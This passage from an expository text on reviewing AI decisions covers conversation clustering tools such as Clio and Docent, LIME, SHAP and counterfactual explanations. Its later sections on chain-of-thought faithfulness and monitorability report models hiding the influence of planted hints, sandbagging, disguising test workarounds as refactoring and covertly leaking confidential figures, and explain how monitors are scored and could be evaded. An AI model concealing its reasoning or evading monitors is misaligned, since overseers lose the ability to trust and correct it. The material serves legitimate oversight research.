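6. **Hierarchy.** A model arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings for analysts to browse.

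For example, a request for a marketing video caption went into a group about social media captions, under the broad heading of digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they generated, covering 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, the figure was 84%, partly, they think, because the model that wrote the test conversations was evasive. People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Errors usually occurred in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Clio's later steps work from the summaries, so they cannot recover what a summary omits.

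An automated grader checked 5,000 conversations for private information at successive stages of Clio's processing. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The grader was itself a language model, though it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed, using a local copy of Clio, that private information can still leak through layers of safeguards that lack formal guarantees. A system called Urania does provide such guarantees.

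Grouping conversations can expose misuse that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. For safety work of this kind, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

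Clio is poorly suited to rare events, and Tamkin and colleagues say it would miss an isolated case of extreme misuse. The question asked about each conversation in the first step also limits what Clio can find. If the shop summarised each conversation by what the customer wanted, its wrong refunds would be scattered among groups for coffee machines, kettles and late parcels. Asking what the agent did with the refund policy would be more likely to put them in the same group.

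Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions and had Claude answer them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude, whose users ask for different things.

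Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the results of one question from Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will name one every time, which for a scanner would be a specificity of zero. The instructions for describing groups also encourage Claude to identify harmful behaviour clearly, and the descriptions sometimes overstate it. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed.

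### Docent

Transluce released Docent in 2025 for reviewers who are allowed to read the transcripts but have too many to get through. The early version summarised transcripts, searched them for a behaviour described in ordinary language, and grouped the results. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, the tool found a case in which GPT-4o, after repeatedly failing a task, started writing nonsense about "chestnut facts", a behaviour nobody would have thought to write a scanner for. Mohl and colleagues report that Kapoor and others used Docent in a study that collected 21,730 agent runs, and found a bug that had leaked data to one of the agents.

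Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends the original search as the main way to use Docent. Instead, a coding agent drafts a plan for the analysis, which the reviewer can revise. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model first checks each transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist and describes what the agent was trying to do. A separate step then groups these descriptions by cause. Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains how to keep dividing the groups until each describes a fault specific enough for a developer to fix.

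A reviewer who doubts one of Docent's groups can open the transcripts in it, which the outside researchers using Anthropic Insights could not do. Reviewers still cannot tell how common a fault is from the size of a group, because the language model that found the cases will have missed some and wrongly included others. To measure how common a fault is, Transluce has reviewers refine the description of the behaviour into detailed rules that a language model can apply consistently. To correct the count, they would then need to compare the model's labels with their own on a sample of transcripts.

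## Explaining one decision from inputs and outputs

When a search turns up a decision that looks wrong, a reviewer has to explain it. Several methods need only black-box access, because they replay the case with something changed.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant with a low income and one missed payment a refusal probability of 0.80. The reviewer tries the other combinations:

| | No missed payment | One missed payment |
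|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If these were the model's only two inputs (its features), the table would describe the model completely and nobody would need a further explanation. With 20 yes-or-no features, the table would have more than a million entries. Explanation methods reduce such a table to a few numbers or a sentence, and each method leaves something out.

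### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model around one case. To explain how a model classified an email, for example, it works as follows:

1. It lists the words in the email.
2. It makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. It runs the original model on every copy.
4. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original email.
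5. It fits a linear model, which adds up a score for each word, to the original model's outputs. The highest-scoring words are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, π is the weighting by similarity, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The penalty can simply forbid g from using more than, say, ten words. LIME relies on the fact that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so a linear model may fit well near one case even if it would fit badly elsewhere.

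Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME showed that for one post the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help with posts from anywhere else, and this could not be seen from its accuracy score.

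If the model's output is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear model will fit it well, though a reviewer can measure how poor the fit is. LIME also cannot identify a cause that is missing from its list of parts. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", hiding patches of the photograph won't reveal that the colour was responsible. Random sampling also adds some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

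### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that uses them to divide a model's output among its features. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

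In the loan example, low income raises the refusal probability by 0.10 (from 0.20 to 0.30) if it comes first, and by 0.30 (from 0.50 to 0.80) if it comes after the missed payment. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The missed payment adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.40. The two values add up to 0.60, the whole rise from the baseline of 0.20 to 0.80.

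For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, v(S) is the model's output when it has only those features, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always ½, so the value for income is ½(0.30 − 0.20) + ½(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20.

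Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to give each feature one additive score that has three properties. The scores add up to the model's output. An absent feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

Even with these properties, the scores can obscure how features work together. Separately, the two problems on the applicant's file would add 0.10 and 0.30. A further 0.20 arises only when she has both, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them, giving scores of 0.20 and 0.40. Someone who saw only those scores could not tell that part of each came from the combination.

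An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to replace an "absent" feature with a value from somewhere else, usually from other people in the training data. The choice of these people is the baseline, and it changes the answer:

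| Baseline applicants | Their refusal probability | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, no missed payment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Low income, no missed payment | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary income, one missed payment | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Equal mix of the first two groups | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

All four rows are correct, because each compares the applicant with different people. But a bank that wanted to say her income played no part could choose the second row, so this kind of explanation is incomplete without its baseline. The usual shortcut also treats features as independent, so it may combine one person's age with another's employment history and test the model on a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

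### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to the refusal than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people this directly. In their example, a bank tells someone that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that he would have got it with an income of £45,000. The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that gives the desired result.

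To find one, a program leaves the model alone and adjusts the case. It looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′.

There are usually many such changes. If the bank refuses anyone with a probability above 0.60, an ordinary income would bring the applicant down to 0.50 and a clean payment record would bring her down to 0.30, so either would be enough. If the cut-off were 0.40, only the clean payment record would be enough. With features that vary continuously, she could also combine a slightly higher income with slightly lower debts in many ways. The smallest change may be one she can't make, such as undoing a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different changes.

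The smallest change depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would give an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, simple squared distance led to a proposed grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When they kept the same network but measured each change relative to how much that feature varies among students, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

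For the two Black students in the table of examples, the proposed change included becoming white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the predictions don't depend on race, because each counterfactual describes only some of the features a decision depends on.

A reviewer can check a counterfactual by running the altered case through the model. The counterfactual holds only for that version of the model, so the applicant could raise her income as advised and still be refused under the bank's next version. The check also doesn't settle whether a court would accept the explanation.

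### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. LIME and SHAP can give different scores for the loan decision without either being wrong. If LIME gives almost all its weight to copies that differ from the applicant's file in at most one feature, it will score income at about 0.30 and the missed payment at about 0.50, while SHAP scores them at 0.20 and 0.40. LIME's scores describe how the output changes close to her case, while SHAP's describe the whole change from the baseline to her case.

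For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to find out how often explanation methods disagree. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, and bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

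The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Two were LIME and Kernel SHAP. The other four use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes, and computing these normally requires access to the model's internals. On records of American criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so the features that one method ranked high, the other tended to rank low. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

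In a separate online study, 25 people, about half of them academics, looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours a plausible explanation over a faithful one. Krishna and colleagues also report that only 14 of the participants had met disagreements between explanations in their own work, and that 12 of those (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or had no idea how to resolve them.

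*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when a developer has trained for it. Methods can also agree and still mislead, since Slack and others showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model for which both LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking attributions.

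### The impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that using a positive Shapley value to infer that raising the feature would raise the output, as people often do, can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers any method that is "complete" and "linear". A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods Krishna and colleagues tested, have both properties.

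Suppose a model whose only feature is income gives the applicant a refusal probability of 0.80 and baseline applicants an average of 0.50. Any complete method must then give income a score of 0.30. Earning £1,000 more would lower her probability of refusal in one such model but raise it in another that has a kink near her income. The score is 0.30 in both, so she cannot tell from it whether earning more would help.

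The theorem compares two possible behaviours of the model near a case, such as rising or falling with income. For any test that relies only on the attribution, it states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does as well as this, with 50% for each.

The theorem requires that the feature can take a range of values around the case and that the baseline includes people outside the part of that range under study. The family of models must also be flexible enough to have the behaviour in question near the case and behave differently elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, or to the two-feature loan table, where each feature has only two values.

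It is also a worst-case result, because sensitivity and specificity are measured on the least favourable model in the family. Attributions may be reliable for many real models, but a reviewer cannot tell from an attribution alone whether her model is one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary models by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied single features and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it moved much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, perhaps because those networks were fairly simple, but every method did about as well as guessing on images.

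Scoring features one at a time is also less reliable when they are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that these scores can fail even on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring the group as a whole. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. For example, if income and savings rise together, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on savings, so a faithful ranking could change when the bank retrained its model.

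Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model until it is answered. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can run her file through the model at 50 different incomes and compare the results. Questions about many features at once need far more queries. In one of their examples, a reviewer wants to know whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

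### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a bank should avoid needing such explanations by making high-stakes decisions with models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or points systems. She argues that an explanation of a complicated model cannot match it perfectly, because if it did, the bank could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and nobody knows which ones.

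Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may depend on those and not on race itself.

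She also objects to complexity. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and defendants could check it for mistakes themselves. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else.

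Her evidence on credit is more relevant to the bank. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black-box model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and one she had helped build won a prize. She suggests that interpretable models can match black boxes because a limited dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and a large enough set probably includes a simple one. Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does equally well, or at least make companies report how well interpretable models perform.

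Companies object that publishing a model would destroy its commercial value. Rudin accepts that interpretable models are hard to sell and suggests paying developers a lump sum instead. Another objection is that applicants would game a public model. She replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when someone becomes a better risk. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, but thinks this costs less than a flawed decision.

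The objection about accuracy is harder to settle. Krishna and colleagues say that complex models are often more accurate than simple ones, while Rudin says the difference is usually small for tabular data with meaningful features. Her examples from credit and criminal records support this, and she also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and lose little accuracy. But this evidence doesn't show that a few rules could replace an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds.

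Readable models may also help people less than Rudin hopes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. If a black box has already been used to refuse someone, replacing it with a readable model will not explain that refusal.

### Whether explanations help people decide

Studies published in 2026 give little support for the idea that an imperfect explanation can still help a loan officer judge when to overrule the model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote for predictions, rather than a model's own reasoning trace. People relied on the predictions more when they saw an explanation, but on average their decisions were no more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made people slower,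 and fewer of those who saw them outperformed the AI alone.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems that used Shapley values. Standard numerical scores for explanation quality poorly predicted whether people found an explanation clear. Explanations could also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Jesus and others in which people were less accurate with LIME and SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. It also cites work from 2025 in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

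Relying more on a model is not bad in itself. If a model is right 80% of the time, a loan officer who always follows it will be too. An explanation can improve her decisions only if it helps her spot the cases the model gets wrong. Many of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting good advice). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), however, cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

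These methods are most reliable when someone can check the result. After LIME highlighted the word "Posting", the researchers could count how often it appeared in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same approach to reveal when a medical model relies on patients' ID numbers. A counterfactual can give an applicant a target, as long as the bank first runs it through the current model.

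Explanations can also help people find errors in the data. If the applicant's "low income" were a blank field read as zero, as in the earlier loan example, SHAP would still give income a contribution of 0.20, because that is how the model used the number it received. But a letter telling her she would have got the loan with a higher income might prompt her to ask what income the bank had on file.

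## Using a model's own words as an explanation

The bank's loan model could only return a score, but a language model can also give reasons in words. The shop's supervisor could read the reasoning trace the agent wrote before it paid the $480, or he could ask the agent afterwards why it paid. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats the trace and the later answer as separate kinds of explanation and tests each.

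A trace can help cause an action, because a model produces each token from all the text before it, including its own trace. A sentence such as "the policy covers any damage" may therefore have helped cause the payment. An answer given the next day could not have affected the payment. The model produces that answer by continuing the conversation with a likely reply. Like the bank clerk's explanation about the applicant's debts, a likely reply to "Why did you do that?" is a plausible reason, whether or not it was the real one.

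### Testing a trace with planted hints

Researchers have no list of a model's true reasons to check its trace against, so they supply a reason themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the trace mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced runs in which the trace mentions the hint.

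This kind of test goes back to Turpin and others in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. The same year, Lanham and others cut short or reworded Claude models' reasoning traces, or inserted mistakes into them, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning is removed, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. How much the answer depended on the trace varied a great deal from task to task.

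In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. They added six types of hint to questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. After a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

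Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. In 10,276 runs the model changed its answer to the hinted one. He then had two automated graders decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
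| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely worked.)

A measured faithfulness rate depends partly on the grader, and the two graders disagree most when the hint is a professor's answer. The keyword grader accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", while Sonnet had to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Sonnet could therefore reject a trace that the keyword grader accepted, such as one in which the model mentions the professor, says it will work the problem out independently and then arrives at his answer. Young did not check either grader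 against human labels.

By Sonnet's count, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and others had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his grader defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the provider may have updated the model in between. He ran each question only once without a hint. Some answers would have changed to the hinted one by chance. In those cases the hint had not influenced the answer, so a trace that did not mention it was not misleading.

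In a rougher count based on keywords alone, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A customer who sees only the agent's reply, or a shop whose provider withholds the trace, would miss about two thirds of these admissions on average. They would miss far fewer with a model such as Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledged the hint in 79.9% of its answers.

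### When a task forces reasoning into text

Traces may still be useful for safety work when faithfulness rates are low. In 2025, Korbak and others proposed reading traces to catch harmful intentions before a model acts on them. This requires the reasoning behind dangerous actions to appear in the text, but it does not require every trace to be complete. There is reason to expect that reasoning to appear when the action is difficult.

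A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of calculations, called layers. One trip through the stack is a forward pass, and it limits how much the model can work out before writing something. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and others (2025) therefore distinguished two uses of a trace. A trace may justify an answer the model could have given immediately, in which case it need not include the real reason. It may instead carry out a calculation that does not fit into one forward pass, and then at least part of the calculation has to be in the text.

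Researchers gave Google's Gemini models two kinds of hint. Simple hints stated a wrong answer in a tag, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to compute the wrong answer. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They seldom followed complex hints, and when they did, the reasoning trace often showed it.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. They gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly, because a model that can't answer a question may follow any hint. They then measured how often it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and one other model to 38 for GPT-5.5.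 For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, though it had received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always mentioned them.

The experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to work out complex hints without writing down their reasoning or were less inclined to follow them. Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. When Dhoot and colleagues made models answer without a reasoning trace, most got much worse at multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points of accuracy. A reviewer who finds that one model must write out its multiplication therefore can't assume that another model must do so too.

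Models also tended to write out their reasoning when they didn't need to. Across all the harder kinds of hint the researchers tried, no model followed more than 30% of the hints without mentioning it, even where it could have worked them out without writing anything down. The researchers guess that training has entrenched this tendency. If so, further training could remove it, particularly if developers penalise models for what a monitor finds in their written reasoning.

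Comparing four saved versions of the model OLMo-3 offers some evidence of how this happens. After training on example answers, the model followed simple hints most often, but it was also most open about them. In its traces, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the planted answer key disagreed, and then gave the key's answer anyway. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the model followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it often argued for the hinted answer and presented it as its own conclusion. A reviewer reading such a trace would see ordinary reasoning with a mistake in it. This is only one model, and other developers' training may have different effects.

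This argument doesn't apply to the refund. Reading a policy that promises a full refund and paying $480 takes almost no calculation, so the agent didn't have to write down its reason.

### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for what they call monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines this as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from, for example, its trace. The trace has to contain the relevant information in a form the monitor can understand, but it doesn't have to be complete. If a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its trace is not fully faithful, but any monitor that can multiply will still follow it.

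In each test, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types:

- **Intervention.** The testers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
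- **Outcome-property.** The testers can measure some feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The monitor may see only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score is called g-mean². The g-mean, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines it, is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, so its square is simply

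g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags every run has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so it scores 0. One that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 20% of runs without a hint and 60% with one. The hint's total effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so it accounts for at least 0.40 / 0.60, or two thirds, of the hinted runs that end in C. A monitor that attributed only those runs to the hint would be correct. A related score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the monitor's detection rate by this fraction and caps the result at 1. A monitor that attributed half the C answers to the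 hint would score 0.50 / 0.67 = 0.75.

Chance can distort these scores. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. Even if the intervention does nothing, about half the problems will appear to show a positive effect, and the 2025 method kept all of them. In one test, the monitor seemed to get worse at spotting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as training went on. When Guan and colleagues looked again, they concluded that the intervention had largely stopped making the model sandbag, so there was little for the monitor to find. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score.

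OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that, measured with the corrected method, the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. According to the system card, this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap between the models was smaller among longer traces, but it didn't always disappear. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its traces gave reasons that looked independent of the patient, rather like OLMo-3's after DPO. On coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction.

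Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers cited the hint more often. In another test, both models covertly leaked confidential figures, and the monitors did better with Astra because it hid the figures in a more obvious place.

A model can become harder to monitor without misbehaving more. OpenAI reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to, but they found no evidence that it could hide reasoning a task required. This fits the argument of Emmons and others.

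That argument would weaken if models could do more work before writing anything. According to news reports, Astra used a "looped" design, which sends text through the same layers several times. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

### Asking the model afterwards

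A model's answer to "Why did you do that?" could be more than a guess if the model had some access to its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by altering the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and asking whether they noticed. These states consist of activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To get a pattern that represented a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt about that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. He repeated the test with different layers and strengths.

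At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it had not inferred this from its own words. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

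Failures were much more common. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even successful answers described how the thought felt. He could not verify these descriptions, and the model may have made them up.

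In another experiment, closer to what a reviewer would ask, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it in the next turn. In his example, Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" before the point where the word appeared, the model said it had intended the word. Its account of what it had meant therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. A different model can't draw on that state when a supervisor gives it the log, because it has only the text.

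*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in models with public weights, and evidence that training partly suppresses it. Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections in one setting. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, in which case a model's denial is poor evidence that it had none.

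Detecting a planted concept is still a long way from explaining a refund. For that, a model would need what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls privileged access, meaning information about itself that nobody could reliably recover by studying its behaviour from outside. The evidence is mixed:

- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after a little training, models explained their own internal features more accurately than other models trained for the same job.
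- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better for predicting what they would do next.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Both improved at predicting themselves, but each model was predicted just as well by the other, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access.

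These experiments tested different abilities, and a model may have some access to its internal features without being any better at predicting its own behaviour. For a reviewer, the source of an explanation matters less than whether it helps predict what the model does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a test in which someone predicts how the model will answer a changed question, first without its explanation and then with it, and compares both predictions with the model's actual answer. If the agent's remark that "our policy covers damage" helps the supervisor predict what it would pay for a dented kettle, he has learned something about the agent from the remark, however the agent arrived at it.

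### What a reviewer can infer from a trace

Suppose the agent's trace had contained the sentence "The customer sounds angry, so I'll refund everything." The supervisor could infer that the model was working from text that included this idea when it issued the refund, which makes the customer's tone a good candidate for the cause. He couldn't yet infer that her tone changed the outcome, because the March policy alone might have produced the same refund. To test this, he could replay the case with a politely worded complaint, or delete the sentence from the trace and let the model continue, much as Lanham and others did.

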